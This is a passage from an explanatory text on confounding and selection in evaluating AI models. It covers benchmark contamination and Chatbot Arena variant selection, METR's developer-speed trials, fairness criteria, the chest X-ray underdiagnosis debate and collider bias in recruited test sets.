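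The ranking of the methods also depends on the estimand. Representation-EXP was the worst at recommending a model for each article. Yet in a comparison that used 20,000 log records and 100 to 800 randomised ratings, it had the smallest error in estimating each system's average rating: 0.020, compared with 0.048 for the log-only estimator and 0.084 for the experiment-only one.

The coding test used real software problems from the SWE-bench Verified benchmark, with one stored patch from each coding agent for each problem. Each patch had separate scores for whether it fixed the problem, its size, its locality and its focus on the issue. When the overall rating ignored whether the patch worked, Representation-EXP had a regret 0.0039 lower than the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. Its regret was about equal to theirs when success had a weight of 0.25, and 0.0415 higher when success had full weight.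 Representation-EXP's simplified description of a patch contained information about size and focus but little about whether the patch worked.

Both tests used real outputs and grades, but the researchers constructed the "logs" and "experiments" by resampling that data under rules they chose. The results show how the estimators behave when the assumptions hold by design, but cannot show how strong confounding is in any company's real log. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend a live randomised trial before anyone relies on a ranking.

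### Practice on the test task

Developers affect a comparison earlier, when they choose what to train their models on. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish training on the test data, which breaks the rules, from training on the test task, which they consider acceptable or at least unavoidable. A developer may add question-and-answer examples to the training text, rewrite documents to resemble exam questions, or keep whichever mix of data raises benchmark scores. If two models have equal knowledge, the one with more practice at the format will score higher.

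In a causal diagram, the developer and when they worked are the common cause of a model's design and the amount of practice it received. A team that built a model in 2024 probably designed it differently from a team in 2022, and probably also gave it more practice. Attributing the whole difference in scores to design omits the path through practice.

The researchers tested 56 base models, which have had no further training as chat assistants, on two benchmarks. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and GSM8K of mathematics problems that take several steps. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention such practices, and fitted the equation

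accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N + r.

C is training compute, c is the level below which models score no better than chance, r is chance accuracy, α is the rate of improvement with compute, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the newer models' lead at equal compute, which was 7.3 percentage points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

To adjust for practice, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues fine-tuned all 56 models (trained them a little further) on the same material: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, or about 600,000 mathematics problems. The newer models' lead shrank to 0.5 points on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

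They also checked that the adjustment could remove an advantage they had created themselves. They fine-tuned copies of the older models, compared the copies with the originals, and then fine-tuned both groups. In a further test, they rewrote two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, in MMLU's multiple-choice format.

| Comparison | Benchmark | Lead before equal practice (points) | Lead after |
|---|---|---|---|
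| Newer models against older ones | MMLU | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| Newer models against older ones | GSM8K | 19.1 | 0.5 |
| Older models with extra practice against the originals | MMLU | 8.6 | 0.6 |
| Older models with extra practice against the originals | GSM8K | 22.3 | 0.6 |
| Newer models against older ones | ARC, as multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| Newer models against older ones | HellaSwag, as multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |

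When a gap disappears after extra training, the newer models may only have been more familiar with the task, or they may have had a real skill that the extra training taught to the others. Changing the question format separates these explanations better because it involves no training. ARC and HellaSwag usually do not list the options, and the evaluator checks which option the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. In that form the newer models led by only 0.1 and 1.2 points, and their lead on MMLU fell from 6.8 to 0.8 points when the researchers tested it the same way. So on MMLU the newer models were mostly better at answering multiple-choice questions, with little sign that they knew more. The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because it relies on the extra training.

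The adjustment also changed the rankings of individual model families. Before it, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models were clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the Pythia research models. After it, all three families had similar scores at equal computation. Whether to adjust depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that plans to fine-tune a base model needs the adjusted scores, while the unadjusted scores are more useful to someone who will use a model as it comes, provided the test resembles the intended use.

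A practical weakness of the adjustment is that its result can depend on the practice material. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on a 500-problem benchmark varied by more than 16% depending on the collection.

Their alternative needs only one solved example. They first train each model on that example, rewarding correct answers. They then train it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding whichever answer the model gives most often. Changing the solved example altered accuracy by less than 1%. Models prepared on half of the questions did almost equally well on the other half, which suggests that training on the test questions does not defeat the purpose of the test.

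In published results, models fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning led their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by 27% on average. Once all the models had received the same preparation, the average lead almost vanished. Models trained on outputs from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 kept a consistent advantage, so the preparation does not remove all differences between models.

### Exposure to the answers

The effect of exposure to a test's actual answers is harder to estimate from existing models. Outsiders often cannot see the training data, and leaked questions may be easier or more popular than others. *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) addressed both problems by controlling the exposure.

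LeakScale contains 2,048 newly written programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task has a code-like key and four possible values, only one of which makes the program work. Nothing in the task indicates the correct value, so a model that has not been trained on the answer can only guess. Singh trained two adapters, small sets of added weights, for each model and language. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. Every task therefore has a score with exposure to its answer and a score without it, so differences in difficulty between tasks cancel out.

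Without exposure, accuracy was close to 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure raised Mistral 7B's accuracy by 3.2 percentage points in SQL and 7.2 in Python, and Gemma 4 31B's by 10.7 in SQL and 4.3 in Python. These gains depend on the training setup, which used 64 examples per task, 32 in each of two formats, and adapters that Singh set to between 0.28 and 0.44 of their normal scale. The figures therefore can't be used to correct another model's benchmark score. The experiment does show that exposure alone can raise a score, and that the size of the effect differs between models and kinds of task.

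The gains persisted when Singh paraphrased the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when Singh also renamed the database columns or data fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, found the opposite for competition mathematics. They trained small models from scratch on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 problems. Scores changed little with up to ten copies but rose steeply at about 100. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to practically zero, the same as for models trained without the test set.

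The two tests require different kinds of recall. In LeakScale, the key stays the same in every version of a task, so a model needs only to remember the value paired with that key. The mathematics models had to write out a long solution from memory, and a changed problem no longer triggered the memorised text. Rewording a benchmark can therefore expose memorised solutions, but a score that does not drop after rewording may still depend on leaked facts. The mathematics models were also tiny by present standards, with at most 344 million parameters.

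### Publishing the best of many variants

A developer can also improve a published score by choosing which result to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Its operators use the votes to score each model with the Bradley-Terry method, which takes the strength of the opponents into account. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that companies could test several unreleased variants privately and make only one public. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google in the same period, but none from academic laboratories.

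Publishing only the highest score among several variants raises the expected score even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured score is the true score plus a random error, because it comes from a limited number of votes. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants and publishes the highest score. If the errors follow a normal distribution, each has a 0.933 chance of being below 1.5 standard errors, so the chance that all ten are below it is 0.933 to the tenth power, or 0.50. The published score is therefore more than 1.5 standard errors too high half the time, and on average it is 1.54 standard errors too high. This average grows slowly with more variants, to about 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50.

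Singh and colleagues tried this on the site itself by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error was about 11 points, and the best of ten identical copies would score about 17 points too high on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* notes that the intervals of the two identical copies overlap, so the difference in their scores is ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but a company exploits such noise when it picks the highest of several scores.

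LMArena's objection to the size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues had illustrated the effect with a simulation but reported its results inconsistently, giving a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena pointed out that the gain depends on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimates the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the arithmetic above if the standard error at that stage is about 5 points.

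The gain also fades after release, because new votes come from people who had no part in the selection. If a model has 3,000 votes from before the choice and collects 3,000 more, pooling them roughly halves the bias. Counting only the new votes would remove the bias at once. LMArena promised a weaker measure. If a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena would label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived.

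When the variants differ in quality, part of the gain is real. If the true scores of ten variants have a standard deviation of 10 points, and the measurement error has the same standard deviation, the highest measured score will be about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points will be a real improvement, and the other 11 will be error. LMArena argues that it is good to help companies find their best model. This does benefit the model's users, but it is less fair to a competitor that had only one attempt.

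The dispute over access is partly about facts. LMArena says that any provider may test as many variants as its capacity allows, that it published this policy in March 2024, and that large companies test more because they build more. It also says it tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard and employs several of the researchers. Willison objected to an earlier reply in which the operators stressed that they publish only the score of the model a company releases. Without the scores of the rejected variants, readers can't tell how many attempts a high score took. Singh and colleagues propose publishing every score and limiting each provider to, for example, three private variants at a time.

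Private testing can also make practice more unequal, because companies receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning data from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-like prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an automated judge, so the result is weak evidence about how real visitors would vote.

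### Tasks that programmers keep back

Randomisation does not prevent selection that happens before it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in its experiments on whether AI tools make programmers faster. In the first, with data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). A second experiment began in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. The developers described each task in advance, and METR then randomised whether they could use AI for it.

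With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable estimates of the tools' effect. More developers than before refused to take part, because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One developer avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take 20 hours by hand.

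Leaving out a few such tasks can change the estimate substantially. Suppose AI saves 90% of the time on a fifth of a developer's tasks and 5% on the rest. The average saving is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 5% = 22%. If the developer withholds the first group, even a perfectly randomised experiment will measure a saving of 5%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks, but the estimand was the effect on all the developer's work.

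Some developers also left tasks unfinished more often when they could not use AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without it. This is the same problem as drop-out from a randomised trial. Suppose half of the tasks take 5 hours by hand and half take 15, and AI reduces both times by 20%. The average is 10 hours without AI and 8 with it. If developers abandon half of the long tasks when they have to work by hand, the average for finished tasks without AI falls to 8.3 hours, and the apparent saving is only 4%.

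METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than its estimates. The direction is plausible, since the missing developers mostly had high expectations of AI, and the missing tasks were mostly ones where developers expected it to help a lot. But expectations can be wrong, and METR's first study found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up were unreliable. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also had trouble reporting how long each task took. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence about how much faster the tools of late 2025 made these developers.

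METR is changing the design and has listed several options. Shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay might persuade more people to accept work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding tasks, but those tasks might be less like their normal work. Records of code and transcripts of AI sessions would include people who refuse to work without AI, but the developers would again choose when to use it. METR could also randomise developers rather than tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would have no reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to join, and the experiment would need more participants to detect the same effect.

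## Comparing a model's accuracy between groups of people

A model can have lower overall accuracy for one group of people than for another simply because the groups have different mixes of easy and hard cases. Suppose a model predicts which patients will fall ill within a year. In both Group A and Group B, it is right for 95% of low-risk patients and 70% of medium-risk patients. Low-risk patients make up 80% of Group A and 40% of Group B, and the rest are medium-risk. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% in Group A, but 0.4 × 95% + 0.6 × 70% = 80% in Group B. The whole gap comes from the different mix of risks.

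Equal overall accuracies can be just as misleading. If the model were right for only 85% of low-risk and 60% of medium-risk patients in Group A, its overall accuracy there would be 80%, the same as in Group B. An evaluator who compared only the overall figures would find no gap, although the model would be 10 percentage points less accurate for Group A at each level of risk.

A disaggregated evaluation reports a model's performance separately for each group of people. Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, point out that the idea is simple but that evaluators' design choices influence the conclusions. One such choice is whether to compare patients at the same risk.

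A better model might not close the gap in the example. Suppose that low-risk patients have a 5% chance of falling ill and medium-risk patients a 30% chance, and that nothing else in the data helps predict who will fall ill within each group. The most accurate model would then predict that every patient will stay well, and would be right for 95% of low-risk patients and 70% of medium-risk patients, however much training data it had.

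### Equal calibration and equal error rates

A model that never flags anyone is useless to a hospital, so suppose the hospital flags all medium-risk patients for a check-up.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who fall ill | 10% | 20% |
| Patients flagged | 20% | 60% |
| Positive predictive value | 30% | 30% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 90% |
| False-positive rate (healthy patients flagged) | 15.6% | 52.5% |

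Whether this is fair depends on the criterion. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, describe several that researchers commonly use:

- Sufficiency, or equal calibration, requires people with the same score to have the same chance of the outcome in every group.
- Predictive parity requires equal positive predictive values.
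- Equalised odds requires equal sensitivity and equal false-positive rates. Separation is a stricter version, in which people with the same outcome have the same distribution of scores in every group.
- Demographic parity requires the same distribution of scores in every group, whatever their outcomes.

The example meets the first two criteria and fails the others. The hospital misses 40% of the patients in Group A who will fall ill, compared with 10% in Group B, but it sends over half of Group B's healthy patients for an unnecessary check-up. Pfohl and colleagues cite earlier proofs that these criteria conflict in general. If a condition is more common in one group, a model that predicts well for each group will be close to calibrated in both, but its error rates will usually differ between them. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* therefore advises choosing the criterion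 according to the clinical use.

### Four ways in which groups can differ

Pfohl and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when to expect a gap in performance between groups. When the inputs influence the outcome, as smoking influences later heart disease, groups can differ in two basic ways.

- Under covariate shift, the groups have different inputs, but people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in both. For example, one group smokes more, but smoking is equally harmful to everyone.
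- Under outcome shift, the groups have the same mix of inputs, but people with the same inputs have different chances of the outcome. Both groups may smoke equally, for instance, while one breathes more polluted air that the data do not record.

In other problems the outcome influences the inputs, as pneumonia causes shadows on an X-ray.

- Under label shift, the condition is more common in one group but looks the same in both.
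- Under presentation shift, the condition is equally common in both groups but looks different.

Real groups may differ in several of these ways at once. The example of Groups A and B is a covariate shift.

The best possible predictor gives each person the true probability of the outcome, given the inputs. Pfohl and colleagues show that even this predictor does not guarantee equal performance across groups in any of these settings. Controlling for the right variable can sometimes explain the gap. It does so if people with the same value of that variable have the same distribution of scores and outcomes in every group. The table lists the variables that are certain to explain the gap.

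| Difference between groups | Best predictor that ignores group | Best predictor that uses group | Any other model that ignores group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Inputs or score | Inputs or score | Inputs |
| Label shift | Outcome | Score | Outcome |
| Outcome shift, presentation shift or a mixture | None of these | Score | None of these |

Under covariate shift, people with the same inputs have the same chance of the outcome in every group, and a model that ignores group gives them the same score. Any difference in accuracy between groups must therefore come from differences in their inputs. Under label shift, people with the outcome have the same distribution of inputs in every group, and so do people without it. A model that ignores group therefore has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, and only measures that depend on how common the outcome is, such as overall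 accuracy, can differ.

Adding group membership to the model's inputs can improve its accuracy but remove this equality. In the label shift that Pfohl and colleagues simulated, half of one group and a tenth of the other have the condition. The only other input follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 in people with the condition and −1 in people without it. These figures determine the properties of the best predictors if the groups are equally large and the model flags everyone whose probability of having the condition is above 50%.

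| | Condition in 50% of group | Condition in 10% of group |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring group: sensitivity | 72% | 72% |
| Ignoring group: false-positive rate | 8% | 8% |
| Ignoring group: accuracy | 82% | 90% |
| Using group: sensitivity | 84% | 46% |
| Using group: false-positive rate | 16% | 2% |
| Using group: accuracy | 84% | 93% |

The predictor that uses group is more accurate in both groups, because the same input implies a higher chance of the condition where the condition is more common. An evaluator who required equal error rates would reject this predictor in favour of the less accurate one. The predictor that uses group is also calibrated in both groups, so people with a score of 30% have a 30% chance of the condition whichever group they belong to. This is why controlling for the score explains the gap.

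### Comparing a group with a reweighted population

To control for a variable in practice, Pfohl and colleagues compare each group with the whole population, reweighted to resemble that group. Let m be a person's contribution to the performance measure, such as 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one, and let V be the control variable. For group a,

w = probability of belonging to group a, given V

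M(a) = sum of w × m over the whole population ÷ sum of w over the whole population

T(a) = average of m in group a − M(a).

If V explains the gap, T(a) should be zero, apart from chance.

In the first example, V is the risk level. If Groups A and B are equally large, 60% of the population is low-risk and 40% medium-risk. A low-risk patient has a one-third chance of belonging to Group B, and a medium-risk patient a three-quarters chance. The reweighted accuracy is (0.6 × 1/3 × 95% + 0.4 × 3/4 × 70%) ÷ (0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 3/4) = 80%. The model's accuracy on Group B is also 80%, so T is zero. Without the weights, the model would have seemed 5 points less accurate on Group B than on the population.

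The method also detects the hidden difference in the second example, where both groups had an accuracy of 80% but the model was 10 points worse for Group A at each level of risk. T is −4.2 points for Group A in that example. Its magnitude is less than 10 points because the population includes Group A, which supplies most of the low-risk patients. T is therefore useful for detecting a difference but understates its size, especially for a large group.

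An advantage of these weights is that they are probabilities, so they cannot exceed 1. Reweighting the group to resemble the population would instead require dividing by the probability of belonging to the group. People of a kind that is rare in the group would then get large weights, and a few of them could dominate the result.

Pfohl and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data, with 50,000 training cases and 20,000 test cases in each setting. They trained one model without group membership, one with it, and a separate model for each group. The results generally matched the theory. For models that did not use group membership, controlling for the inputs removed the differences in performance between groups only under covariate shift or when the inputs revealed the group. Controlling for the outcome removed them only under label shift, and only if the model did not use group membership.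 Controlling for the score removed them whenever the model was calibrated in each group.

The exception for inputs that reveal the group is important for medical images, because neural networks can often recognise a patient's sex and race from them. Leaving group membership out of such a model's inputs may make little difference, since the model could behave as if it had the information. Controlling for the inputs would then appear to explain any gap, whatever its cause.

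The researchers also used California census data from 2013 to 2018 to predict two outcomes for people in six racial and ethnic groups. One was whether a working adult earned more than $50,000, which was true of 20% of the Hispanic group and 50% of the White group. The other was whether someone aged 65 or under with an income below $30,000 had public health insurance. The share who had it ranged from 29% in the Asian group to 51% in the Black group.

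For income, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions only slightly, and differences in the inputs explained much of the performance gap. For insurance, adding race and ethnicity improved the predictions for nearly every group, and differences in the inputs generally did not explain the gap. So people with the same recorded age, schooling, work and other traits must have had different chances of having public insurance depending on their group. The test cannot show why, because nobody knows the causal diagram behind these data.

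One result for income suggested a fault in the models. For the "Other" group, which combined Native American and Pacific Islander people, the same score corresponded to a different chance of a high income than it did for the whole population. Adding race and ethnicity to the inputs did not correct this, but training a separate model for the group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest that the shared model may have fitted the group poorly because the group had only 8,910 of about 950,000 people.

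### Gaps that a control variable hides

Controlling for the inputs cannot show whether better training would reduce a gap or no model could avoid it. Suppose developers train the model in the first example mostly on Group A. The training data then include few medium-risk patients, and the model is right for only 55% of medium-risk patients instead of the achievable 70%. Accuracy falls from 90% to 87% in Group A and from 80% to 71% in Group B. The gap grows from 10 points to 16, but T is still zero because the model is equally bad for medium-risk patients in both groups. Pfohl and colleagues show more generally that, under covariate shift, an arbitrarily bad model passes this test if it ignores group membership.

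Controlling for the score has a similar weakness. A model could give everyone the average risk for their group, say 10% in Group A and 20% in Group B. It would be perfectly calibrated in both groups but useless for deciding which patients within a group need a check-up. Evaluators therefore need to know how well a good model could do for each group. Training a separate model for each group, as Pfohl and colleagues did, gives some indication if the group is large enough.

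A gap in accuracy can be unfair even if a control variable explains it. If a hospital X-rays one group on older machines, that group's images may be blurrier and the model's predictions for them worse. The gap would disappear among patients X-rayed on the same machine, but the hospital would still be giving one group worse predictions. Similarly, Group B might have more medium-risk patients because of poor housing or late treatment, so an evaluator who adjusts for risk would be adjusting for a consequence of group membership.

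There is good reason to report raw gaps in accuracy between groups, meaning gaps calculated without control variables. A patient whose cancer the model misses is no better off if the patient's age or scanner explains the miss, and a hospital needs the raw rates to know how many people in each group the model will fail. Raw gaps also require no assumptions about causes, whereas an analyst who can choose among many control variables may find one that makes an embarrassing gap disappear. But the hospital cannot tell from a raw gap whether to buy new scanners, collect more data or change the model's threshold, and a model with no raw gap may still have a fault. Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting controlled comparisons alongside raw ones, and choosing the control variables from knowledge of how the data arose. If the sample is unrepresentative, both kinds of comparison can be wrong.

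*Fairness Evaluation of Risk Estimation Models for Lung Cancer Screening* (2025) applies a version of this approach. The researchers measured the raw gaps between demographic groups. They then split the patients by each of the ten clinical factors whose frequency differed most between the groups, and compared the groups again within each subset. If the gap shrank and lost statistical significance in both subsets, they treated the factor as a possible confounder. They still judged the gap unfair if the factor was unrelated to lung cancer risk, or if its link with the group came from selection rather than biology. The procedure considers only one factor at a time, so it could miss a gap that several factors cause together. A gap can also lose significance just because the subsets are smaller.

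### The dispute over chest X-rays

A dispute that began in 2021 involved most of these problems. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks on three public collections totalling 707,626 images. The label "no finding" meant that the image showed no disease. They defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of patients with a disease whom the model labelled "no finding", because a hospital that used the model to set priorities might delay these patients' care.

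In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. It was higher still for some combinations of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. The pattern for sex and age was similar in CheXpert, a collection from Stanford. In a collection from the US National Institutes of Health, however, the models underdiagnosed men and patients over 80 the most, though the oldest group was very small.

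The groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false diagnoses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took this as evidence that the models were selectively underdiagnosing these groups, not just making more errors of every kind. But the same pattern would arise if the models ranked patients equally well in every group and gave one group higher "no finding" scores overall. The researchers also reported that different groups did better on another measure. Among patients the model labelled healthy, women and younger people were less likely to be ill, because fewer of them were ill to begin with.

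Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, objected that the study could not separate bias in the models from differences in the data. The groups differed in age and in how often they had each disease. In CheXpert, 7% to 9% of the women over 40 in each racial group were labelled "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of the younger women. They argued that we should expect unequal error rates when one threshold is used for groups that differ in these ways. Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022), in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, made a similar objection in a second letter.

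If the groups differed only in how common the condition is (pure label shift), a model that ignores group would have equal error rates across them, so frequency alone would not produce this effect. But an X-ray also shows a patient's approximate age, and young patients are more often healthy. A model that has learned this will give young patients higher "no finding" scores, even when they are ill. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients, so age could explain some of the racial gap.

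Bernhardt and colleagues also objected to the labels, which the datasets' creators had extracted from radiologists' written reports with software. Any disease that the radiologists had overlooked was therefore missing from the test data as well as the training data. Suppose that 100 people in a group are ill and 100 are healthy, but radiologists have recorded 20 of the ill people as healthy. A perfect model would appear to raise false alarms for 20 of the 120 people recorded as healthy, or 17%. A model that reproduced the radiologists' mistakes would appear to make no errors. The test could therefore make a fair model look unfair, or the reverse. The software also introduced errors. Compared with radiologists' labels, its "no finding" labels in CheXpert had an F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, of only 0.76 out of 1.

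According to *Diagnosis*, a news report in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agreed in their reply with several of these points, including those about differences in disease frequency and the labelling software. However, they maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before hospitals use such models. The two sides were partly answering different questions. Unequal error rates, whatever their cause, are a concern for any hospital that would use the model with one threshold for all groups, but they do not show that the model learned to treat the groups differently.

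### Later tests with balanced data

The critics, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), tested their explanation in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*. They trained a network on each of the two main collections and set its threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. They then drew new test sets from the original ones, with equal numbers from each racial group and with age and disease frequency balanced between groups. In the table, a false positive for "no finding" is an image with disease that the model labelled healthy. Pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

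| Measure | Collection | Test set | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding": false-positive rate | CheXpert | Original | 20% | 20% | 23% |
| | | Balanced | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| | MIMIC-CXR | Original | 19% | 17% | 25% |
| | | Balanced | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Pleural effusion: sensitivity | CheXpert | Original | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| | | Balanced | 78% | 80% | 72% |
| | MIMIC-CXR | Original | 84% | 84% | 79% |
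| | | Balanced | 85% | 82% | 80% |

Balancing removed most of the gap in underdiagnosis, which supports the objection about age and disease. It hardly affected the gap for pleural effusion, which the models missed more often in Black patients. In CheXpert, the model was slightly worse at ranking Black patients for pleural effusion, with an AUROC of 0.85 for Black, 0.87 for White and 0.88 for Asian patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was highest for Black patients, at 0.90, so the lower sensitivity there came from the threshold.

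Glocker and colleagues found similar gaps when they trained a model on one collection and tested it on the other. They concluded that the make-up of the test sets was a more likely cause than bias in the models. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because both collections took their labels from radiologists' reports and could share the same errors. Glocker and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the test data cannot correct wrong labels.

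Finding information about race in a model's features doesn't show that the model uses it to diagnose disease. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models trained to detect disease contain a lot of information about patients' age, sex and race, and linked this to unequal performance. But Glocker and colleagues could predict race about as well from the features of a network trained only on everyday photographs as from those of a disease-detection model, with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.79. Even a network with random weights gave 0.67 to 0.75.

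Papers still report both raw and adjusted gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports raw gaps in underdiagnosis, including one of about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) balances the test set first, so that differences in AUROC reflect the model rather than disease frequency. Like matching, this works only for the variables the researchers balance.

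### Ranking and thresholds in current models

The most extensive comparison so far suggests that the gaps between racial groups come mainly from the shared threshold. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models. They built these by taking the features of nine public image networks and training simple classifiers on them to detect 13 findings. A false positive here is a healthy image that a model flagged as diseased. Within each hospital, the researchers compared the racial groups with the highest and lowest values.

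| Hospital data | Models with a significant gap in AUROC | Models with a significant gap in false-positive rate | Median gap in false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 0 of 117 | 107 of 117 | 12 points |
| CheXpert | 0 of 117 | 54 of 117 | 6 points |

When the researchers pooled the patients from all hospitals, 40 models had a significant racial gap in AUROC. All the Hispanic patients in the comparison came from MIMIC-CXR and most of the Asian patients came from CheXpert, so these gaps could be due to differences between the hospitals.

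Age accounted for most of the gaps between insurance types, since Medicare patients are much older than the others. Comparing patients of similar age within each hospital reduced the number of models with a significant gap in false-positive rate from 116 to 18. Age and X-ray view do not explain all of the difference between racial groups, however. Even among patients of the same hospital, age band and view, 88 of the 117 models had a significant racial gap in false-positive rate.

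Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed disease. Among patients under 40 in MIMIC-CXR, the median model flagged 13% of healthy images from Hispanic patients and 28% from White patients. It detected disease in 50% of the affected images from Hispanic patients and 70% from White patients. This is in the same direction as the 2021 finding for Hispanic patients. But no model had a statistically significant racial gap in sensitivity in either hospital, partly because there are far fewer images with each disease than without it.

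The lack of a significant gap in AUROC is compatible with no true difference between groups in how well the models rank patients, but also with a moderate one. In MIMIC-CXR, the median gap between the best and worst racial groups was 0.060, and a gap had to exceed about 0.082 to reach significance, even before correction for the number of tests. Chance alone would have produced a gap of about 0.046, because the best and worst groups always differ somewhat in practice.

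Counting images as if each came from a different patient causes the opposite error. When Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the racial labels among patients, so that only chance differences remained, tests that treated each image as independent found a statistically significant gap in false-positive rate 52% of the time. Tests that accounted for repeated images of the same patient found one the expected 5% of the time.

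If the model ranks patients about equally well in each group, a hospital can change the error rates by using different thresholds, without retraining the model. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already described problems with setting a separate threshold for each group. Small groups provide too little data, overlapping groups require many more thresholds, and racial identity has no clear boundaries. Equalising both error rates may also require deliberately making the model worse for some patients. Lotfinia and colleagues did not test any threshold method themselves, but they cite a study by Lotter that reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis without using race, by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view.

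The objection about labels has not been resolved. Lotfinia and colleagues found similar gaps whether the underlying image network had been trained on racially balanced data, on ordinary data or not at all. But all their racial comparisons relied on the collections' existing labels. If doctors had overlooked more disease in one group, neither balanced test sets nor new thresholds would reveal it. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the images the most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one.

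## How recruitment into a test set creates false accuracy

A test set with perfect labels can still make a useless model look accurate. This happens when people enter the test set for reasons related to both the condition and the signs the model detects. Recruitment is then a collider, and it can make those signs more common among recruits with the condition than among other recruits, even if the signs and the condition are unrelated in the population.

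Suppose that 10% of a town's 10,000 people have an infection, 20% have a cough, and the two are unrelated. A study recruits 80% of the infected people who cough and 10% of everyone else.

| | People in the town | Chance of recruitment | People in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected, with a cough | 200 | 80% | 160 |
| Infected, no cough | 800 | 10% | 80 |
| Not infected, with a cough | 1,800 | 10% | 180 |
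| Not infected, no cough | 7,200 | 10% | 720 |

A classifier that only detects coughs flags 20% of the infected people in the town and 20% of the uninfected people, so its AUROC there is 0.50. In the study, it flags 160 of the 240 infected people (67%) and 180 of the 900 uninfected people (still 20%). The AUROC of a classifier with two possible outputs is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.73 in the study.

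Holding back some participants for testing would not expose the problem, because they entered the study in the same way as the rest. A developer could also produce this classifier by accident. Coughing predicts infection among the participants, so a model trained on their data would learn to detect coughs.

### The odds-ratio rule and inverse probability weighting

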